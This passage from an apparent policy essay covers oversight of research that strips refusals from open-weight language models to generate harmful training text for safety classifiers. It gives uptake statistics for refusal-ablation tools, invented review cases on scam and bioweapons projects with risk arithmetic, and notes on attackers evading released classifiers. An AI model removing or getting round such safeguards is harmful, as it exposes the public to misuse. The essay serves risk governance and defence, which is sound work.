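But the checklist can't ensure that an answer is adequate or accurate. Young lists the Agnihotri paper as part of a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, so the answer evidently didn't keep the paper out, though a workshop may apply the checklist less strictly than the main conference. The same team answered yes when asked whether the paper discussed both positive and negative effects on society, but the impact statement they cited mentions only positive ones.

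The checklist also comes too late to prevent most of the harm. By the time reviewers read it, the team has made the model and generated the text, and may have put both online. A company that never submits a paper doesn't have to complete the checklist.

The checklist's guidance does protect cautious teams from having a paper rejected simply because it doesn't include code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it would be for a new benchmark. Authors must still give others some reasonable way to check the results, but this can be limited to registered users. A classifier team can therefore keep its de-aligned model private and still publish at the conference.

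NeurIPS could improve the question by asking about each item separately and having authors name the closest public equivalent. It could also make acceptance depend on the answers for the riskiest items. These changes would work best if authors had to answer before posting anything online, which a funder can enforce more easily than a conference.

### Should tools face stricter rules than findings?

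Researchers published the finding behind refusal ablation in 2024, and people with some programming skill could then use it. But the number of new de-aligned models rose sharply, from about 89 a month to about 338, only after the single-command tool appeared in November 2025. This suggests that easy-to-use tools should be treated more strictly than findings.

The November figures support the idea. 10a Labs found no models made with the tool in October and 132 in November, 55.5% of that month's total. The total was therefore about 238, or 149 above the earlier average, and the tool accounts for most of the increase. Other methods still produced about 106 models, so the tool seems to have added to existing production more than it replaced it.

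The number of producers also grew, from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. People who used the tool made an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 for those who retrained models to stop refusing. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's account of who gains from a publication, since many people can type a command but couldn't write the code behind it. Solaiman and colleagues warned in 2019 that easy-to-use interfaces could let unskilled people misuse language models.

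Production could also have increased because more open-weight models were available to modify, particularly from China. The share of new de-aligned models built from Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025. That shift may have contributed to long-term growth, but it came too early to explain a jump in November.

Demand was also growing. People published about 30 new applications a month for de-aligned models in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began before the tool existed, so production might have risen without it, though probably more slowly. Growing demand may also be one reason somebody wrote the tool.

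The records are also incomplete. About 17% of the original models in the 10a Labs data are labeled as ablated but not with a particular tool, so the tool's true share could be higher. The security company ThreatDown counted 75 new models in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026, which confirms the rise but doesn't show which month it began.

Even if the tool caused most of the increase, the finding still matters, because the tool depends on it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that when a paper is published without code, others often write the code themselves. The average of 89 a month also starts in January 2024, before the finding was published, so it could mask a smaller rise afterward. But in January 2024 some producers were already removing refusals by retraining, so keeping the finding secret wouldn't have prevented de-aligned models from spreading.

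These numbers don't measure harm, but they are enough to support a modest rule that researchers publish the finding without releasing code that is easier to use than what is already public. Research code for removing refusals was available for many months before November 2025 without a comparable surge, so ease of use probably matters more than whether the method is public.

People who favour openness reply that defenders need tools too. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued in 2019 that researchers needed access to language models to guard against their misuse. This is a good argument for releasing research code. Agnihotri and colleagues needed a way to ablate models to find out which safety measures survived, and their public code lets others check the result.

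The argument for publishing is weaker for a single-command tool. A safety team can usually manage with research code, so the extra convenience mostly helps people with less skill. The team also doesn't need to publish the code to have its result checked. It could give the code to one outside group, ask the group to repeat the main experiment, and publish the outcome. This favours well-connected researchers, so a neutral board like the one proposed in 2021 could help choose who gets access.

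### Decisions for each item

The table gives a starting point for each decision. A team can depart from it if the reviewer agrees.

| Item | Who benefits | Who could misuse it | Usual choice | When to choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Other researchers, developers and funders | Experts who can build on it | Open | Delay it if a developer needs time to fix a live classifier |
| Removal code | Researchers checking the work, and developers testing their models | People who know the idea but can't write the code | Share on request | Open if equally easy code is public, and withhold if it makes removal much easier |
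| De-aligned model | A few researchers who need the same model | Anyone who can run it | Withhold, then delete | Share on request if a study can't be checked without it |
| Harmful training data | Other classifier teams | People who want usable text or want to train a harmful model | Share on request | Open for common insults and spam, and withhold accurate technical answers |
| Classifier | Small companies and platforms that can't build one | People practising how to get past it | Open | Gate or host it if it guards a live system or covers a very dangerous subject |

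**The findings** should include negative results. If other teams learn that text from a de-aligned model didn't improve the classifier, they may decide not to make such a model. The paper can report results for each category without quoting harmful text, and describe in general terms how the team removed the refusals. If the team finds a way past a classifier in use, it should tell the developer before publishing and agree on a publication date. One of the Brown students told Shevlane and Dafoe that the delay in computer security is often about a month.

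**The removal code** is rarely a classifier team's main contribution, so the team can publish the code that trains and tests the classifier without the part that removes refusals. If the removal method is new, a reviewer should check whether it works on models that resisted earlier methods. If it does, releasing the code could make a whole group of models easier to misuse, so the team should withhold it even if it is awkward to use.

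**The de-aligned model** has the weakest case for release. Lin and colleagues report that cybercriminals increasingly run malicious services on uncensored models, and CTC Sentinel describes tests that found almost no guardrails on ablated models. Publishing the model in an inconvenient format offers little protection because other people can repackage it. In the 10a Labs data, they did so an average of 2.4 times for each original model.

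Young's argument for releasing exact copies is reasonable for a study of refusal removal, because such a study measures the models themselves. A classifier's performance depends on its training text, so most people who want to check it don't need the model that wrote the text. If another researcher needs the model, the team can run that researcher's prompts and send back the answers before the deletion date. The original conditions should apply to those prompts too.

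**Sharing the training data** can prevent some risk as well as add it, because teams that receive the data may not need de-aligned models of their own. This is a good reason to share it with other classifier teams, but that doesn't require an open release. To set conditions on access, teams can adapt the agreement OpenAI used with its GPT-2 partners, which it published as a template. Their own agreement should ban further sharing and set a deletion date.

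The team should decide separately whether to publish prompts and responses. Ordinary harmful questions may be safe to publish even when the answers are not, but new jailbreaks should stay private until the affected developers have had time to respond. The team should remove experts' corrections from anything it shares and leave in the markers that help people exclude the data from other training sets. It could publish the classifier first and reconsider the data six months later, when it knows whether anyone needs the data.

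**The classifier** is usually worth releasing so that other teams can use it. The main risk is that attackers will practise against a private copy. In tests of Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news, articles that had passed a filter built from its detector were harder to detect than unfiltered ones. Training the detector on many of those articles helped, so a team that releases a classifier openly should plan to update it.

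A classifier that grades severity needs more care than one that only answers yes or no, because someone could use the grades to pick out the most actionable answers from a large collection. The team could release a version without the grades. If the team built the classifier from a language model, it should also check before release that users can't get the classifier to write out its harmful training examples.

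## Two proposals taken through review

Both proposals in this section are invented, including the teams and the figures in their applications. A university group wants to use a small model to generate text about scams and hate speech, and a start-up wants to use a large one to generate text about biological weapons.

### The scam project

Three university researchers want to train an output classifier that recognises scams and hate speech. They ask to generate 50,000 examples, half scams and half hate speech, with an 8-billion-parameter model whose refusals have been removed. Other people have already published several de-aligned versions of the same model.

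| Decision | Answer |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Not shown for hate speech, plausible for scams. Approve a trial batch of 2,000 scam examples |
| Added risk | Close to zero |
| Reviewer | One person outside the team, within a month |
| Conditions | Basic tier, plus a test on real scams |
| Publication | Release the findings, classifier and ordinary scam text. Delete the model |

The classifier judges responses, so the team needs harmful ones. It can probably get enough hate speech from public collections and ordinary models. It has a better case for using a model with its refusals removed to write scams, if it can name recent types that the public collections lack.

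*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) is a close precedent for using this kind of text. In that study, uncensored models rewrote 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan. A moderation tool still flagged 184 of the rewrites, and tests on those 184 found no significant difference between the original and rewritten versions. But the tests measured how chatbots handle harmful text, not how well a classifier learns from it.

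A classifier can also learn the quirks of synthetic text, such as its length or repetitiveness, and then fail on real messages. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) therefore recommends testing classifiers on an independent collection of real harmful content before deployment. The reviewer should require such a test on scams that members of the public have reported.

The added risk is tiny because a thief would gain little. Of the applications 10a Labs examined, 43% mentioned a registry that lets users set up a model with a single command. Buying similar text from a commercial service would cost only about $125.

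### The scam project in numbers

The calculation compares the misuse that the classifier prevents with the added risk, which is the chance of a leak multiplied by the harm it would cause beyond what public material already allows. It counts only the misuse prevented by using the de-aligned model's text, beyond what the team's best alternative classifier would stop. It assumes that something better will replace the classifier in a year, so each month of review means one less month of protection. It excludes the cost of the research, which is left for the funder to consider.

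All the inputs are assumptions. With the central values, the classifier prevents $18,300 of harm in the eleven months after review and the added risk is $500, so the net value is about $17,800. Each row below changes one input and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Range | Net value across the range | Decision reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak | 5% | 1% to 50% | $18,200 to $13,300 | Never |
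| Harm beyond what is public | $10,000 | $0 to $200,000 | $18,300 to $8,300 | Above about $367,000 |
| Misuse prevented per year | $20,000 | $0 to $200,000 | −$500 to $182,800 | Below about $550 |
| Delay | 1 month | 0 to 6 months | $19,500 to $9,500 | After more than 11 months |

The amount of misuse prevented is the only estimate that could reverse the decision if it changed within its plausible range. The reviewer therefore needs to know whether the text improves the classifier, which the trial batch will show. Each month of delay costs about $1,700, more than three times the expected loss from the added risk of a leak, so a long review would do more harm than the risk it was meant to reduce.

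### The bioweapons project

A six-person start-up sells classifiers to companies that run chatbots. It wants 20,000 detailed answers to questions about biological weapons, generated by a large open-weight model that came out two months ago. Nobody has published a version of the model without refusals, so the start-up would remove them itself. It also plans to pay a virologist to correct the answers.

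| Decision | Answer |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Not shown. Train on prompts first and measure what the classifier misses |
| Added risk | Possibly very large, and hard to estimate |
| Reviewer | An outside committee with biosecurity expertise, plus the start-up's main funder |
| Conditions | If approved later, restricted tier and no expert corrections |
| Publication | General findings only. Offer the classifier as a hosted service, withhold the removal code, and delete the model and answers |

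The start-up may not need harmful answers at all. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise requests for toxic proteins, using only 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. It blocked 98.9% of 631 new harmful prompts and wrongly blocked 1.0% of 300 harmless ones. When the harmful requests were disguised as legitimate research, it blocked 92.0%. Toxic proteins are a narrow subject, and Quan and colleagues conclude that filtering prompts alone cannot solve the problem.

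Their results also weaken the case for removing refusals, because 20 of the 32 ordinary models they tested refused fewer than 5% of the toxin requests. It is unclear whether a classifier would learn much from the answers, since the best language model they tried as a judge recognised only 17.5% of the protein sequences that specialist software had flagged as potentially toxic.

No one is required to review this project, because the start-up has no ethics board or federal grant and its work is purely computational. Its investors or customers would have to insist on a review committee. Whatever else the committee decides, it should rule out the virologist's corrections, since the classifier probably doesn't need them.

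### The bioweapons project in numbers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) provides a starting estimate of the harm. It considers AI that enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% interval for the 14,000 figure is 1,200 to 305,000.

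Other evidence is mixed. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities. But a trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from AI in laboratory work. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of participants with AI models completed three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Forecasters who learned this lowered their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer models have since surpassed them.

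The calculation takes Righetti's 12,000 extra deaths a year as the harm from "full AI help" and adds these assumptions:

- The chance of a leak is 1%.
- A leak would supply 5% of full AI help beyond what public models offer.
- A public equivalent will appear after six months on average.
- The customers' chatbots would otherwise supply 1% of full AI help.
- The de-aligned model's text lets the classifier stop an extra 4% of that misuse. This is half of what a prompts-only classifier would miss if it caught 92%.
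- Review takes three months, and the classifier is useful until a year from now.

The third assumption borrows from Commey (2026). *Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats the arrival of a public substitute as a random event with a constant rate. With an average wait of six months, the chance that no substitute exists after *t* years is e^(−2*t*), or 61% after three months. If there still isn't one by then, the expected wait is another six months.

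**Expected deaths from a leak:** 1% × 12,000 × 5% × 0.5 years × 61% ≈ 1.8

**Expected deaths prevented:** 12,000 × 1% × 4% × 0.75 years = 3.6

The project therefore prevents 1.8 more deaths than it causes, but this result is fragile.

| Input | Central value | Range | Net deaths prevented across the range | Decision reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak | 1% | 0.1% to 10% | 3.4 to −14.6 | Above 2% |
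| Share of full AI help added by a leak | 5% | 0.5% to 50% | 3.4 to −14.6 | Above 10% |
| Average wait for a public equivalent | 6 months | 1 month to 2 years | 3.6 to −7.0 | Above 10 months |
| Share supplied by customers' chatbots | 1% | 0.1% to 10% | −1.5 to 34 | Below 0.5% |
| Extra misuse stopped | 4% | 0% to 8% | −1.8 to 5.4 | Below 2% |
| Delay | 3 months | 0 to 12 months | 1.8 to −0.4 | After about 11 months |
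| Yearly deaths from full AI help | 12,000 | 100 to 300,000 | 0.01 to 45 | Never |

An error of a factor of two or less in any one of five inputs would reverse the decision. Experts disagree most about the danger of AI-assisted bioterrorism, but no error in that input would reverse it. The input multiplies the deaths from a leak and the deaths prevented by the same factor, so it changes the size of both but not which is larger.

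Delay does much less harm here than in the scam project. Waiting three months means the project prevents 1.2 fewer deaths, but it also reduces the expected deaths from a leak by about 1.2, because a public equivalent may appear in the meantime.

The start-up could replace one of these guesses with a measurement. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes paying testers to get past a safeguard, timing them, and comparing their times with how long a novice attacker would keep trying. Running that test on a prompts-only classifier would show how much misuse a better classifier could still stop.

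### Why the ranking is more reliable than the verdict

Righetti values 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, or $8.3 million each. At that rate, the bioweapons project's added risk is about $15 million, roughly 30,000 times the scam project's $500.

It would take several large errors at once to reverse that order. Suppose the chance of a leak from the start-up and the help a leak would add are both a tenth of their central values, while the scam project's leak chance and harm are both at the top of their ranges. The bioweapons project is still riskier, at about $150,000 compared with $100,000. If the average wait for a public equivalent were also four months instead of six, the bioweapons project's added risk would fall to about $79,000, and the order would reverse.

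By contrast, an error of a factor of two could change the verdict on the bioweapons project, and estimates of this kind often differ by much more. *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (Rozell, 2015) compares two estimates based on the same records of laboratory infections. One was a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic per laboratory per year. The other, which allowed for extra precautions at one laboratory, implied one pandemic every 33 billion years. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a later assessment commissioned by the US government gave a range of 0.002% to 0.1% a year for the whole country, which is still a fifty-fold spread.

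Biologists have accident records to work from. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013) note in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* that US laboratories reported 639 releases of dangerous agents between 2004 and 2010, including 11 infections. No comparable count exists for de-aligned models.

Benefits are even harder to estimate. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* explains that analysts can list the steps by which an accident becomes a pandemic, but can't do the same for discoveries. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* points out that people's opinions of the research may also affect their estimates of its risk. A start-up that needs the product will tend to estimate a low chance of a leak, and a reviewer who dislikes the project a high one.

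A funder can still use the ranking to decide which project needs committee review and which needs only a short form. Rozell doubts that a calculation can settle whether dangerous research is justified, but thinks it can help researchers find a safer design.

### Three defensible answers on the bioweapons project

A reviewer who favours **approval under strict conditions** could argue that prompt filters miss disguised requests and that reading the answers helps catch them. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate checks with one classifier that read the whole exchange, testers found 2.2 times fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt. That figure is uncertain because it rests on only two vulnerabilities in the new system. The reviewer could add that a well-funded attacker can remove the model's refusals without help, so a ban mainly holds back defenders. Commey shows that restricting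 access can hold defenders back more when attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. With an offline machine and no expert corrections, the chance of a leak could plausibly be below 2%.

The case for a **prompts-only redesign** is that it removes the hazard instead of guarding it. Rozell gives an example from 2014, when a US government laboratory may have exposed its workers to live anthrax. The internal review noted that the experiment could have used a harmless strain. A prompts-only classifier might also be able to judge answers, since Cunningham and colleagues used their ordinary input classifier on whole exchanges without special training. The start-up would have to test whether this works for a classifier trained on a few hundred prompts.

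A reviewer who favours **refusal** could start from a rule that Lipsitch and Galvani take from the Nuremberg Code in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). Research that endangers lives is acceptable only if its benefits are large enough and no safer method can provide them. The start-up hasn't shown that safer methods would fall short. There is also reason to doubt its leak estimate. US officials first put the chance of an escape from a planned animal disease laboratory in Kansas at over 70% in 50 years, then cut it to 0.11%. Klotz and Sylvester report in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (2014) that the expert committee overseeing the work blamed the drop on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates".

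Refusing the proposal also makes sense to someone who gives extra weight to catastrophes. The 1.8 expected deaths from a leak equal slightly less than a one-in-a-million chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, the toll Righetti assumes. If twenty start-ups each ran a 1% risk, the chance of at least one leak would be 18%. Reviewers can reconsider a refusal in six months, but nobody can recall a leaked model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that removing a model from hosting sites stops many casual users, but not determined ones.

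The prompts-only redesign is the best first step, mainly because it can start at once. If the customers' existing safeguards stop 85% of misuse and a prompts-only classifier would stop 92%, having the classifier three months earlier would prevent 2.1 expected deaths. That is more than the net benefit of the original proposal, and it adds almost no risk. The start-up could apply again to include harmful answers if tests show that the classifier misses a lot. By then a developer may have agreed to supply them, or a public equivalent may exist.

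### Questions for reviewers

Several of these questions adapt the principles that US officials used for research on enhanced pathogens. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* lists these principles, which include independent scientific review, a search for safer methods and the ability to respond to accidents.

**Necessity**

1. Will the classifier read prompts, responses or both?
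2. Which public collections and ordinary models has the team tried, and what was missing from each?
3. Has the team asked a developer to generate the text on its own helpful-only model?
4. How much does a trial batch improve the classifier's results on real examples?

**Added risk**

5. What is the closest public equivalent, and how do the two models compare in tests of knowledge?
6. If there is no equivalent, how soon is one likely to appear, and what is the evidence?
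7. Will anyone correct, rank or explain dangerous answers?
8. What range does the team give for the chance of a leak, and who outside the team has checked it?
9. Which input would reverse the decision, and could a cheap test narrow it down?

**Reviewer**

10. Who has the right expertise and nothing to gain from approval?
11. Can that person or committee stop the project?
12. Do the model's licence and the law allow the work?

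**Conditions**

13. Would a safer design provide most of the benefit?
14. Who can use the model, where does it run, and who reads the logs?
15. What result would stop the work or move it to a stricter tier?
16. When will the team delete the model and data, and who will confirm it?
17. Whom will the team call in the first hour after a leak?

**Publication**

18. Who needs each item, and could they manage without it?
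19. What could a malicious reader do with it that they can't do now?
20. Who will decide on requests for access, and for how long?

**Timing**

21. What does each month of review cost, and can a safer part of the project start in the meantime?
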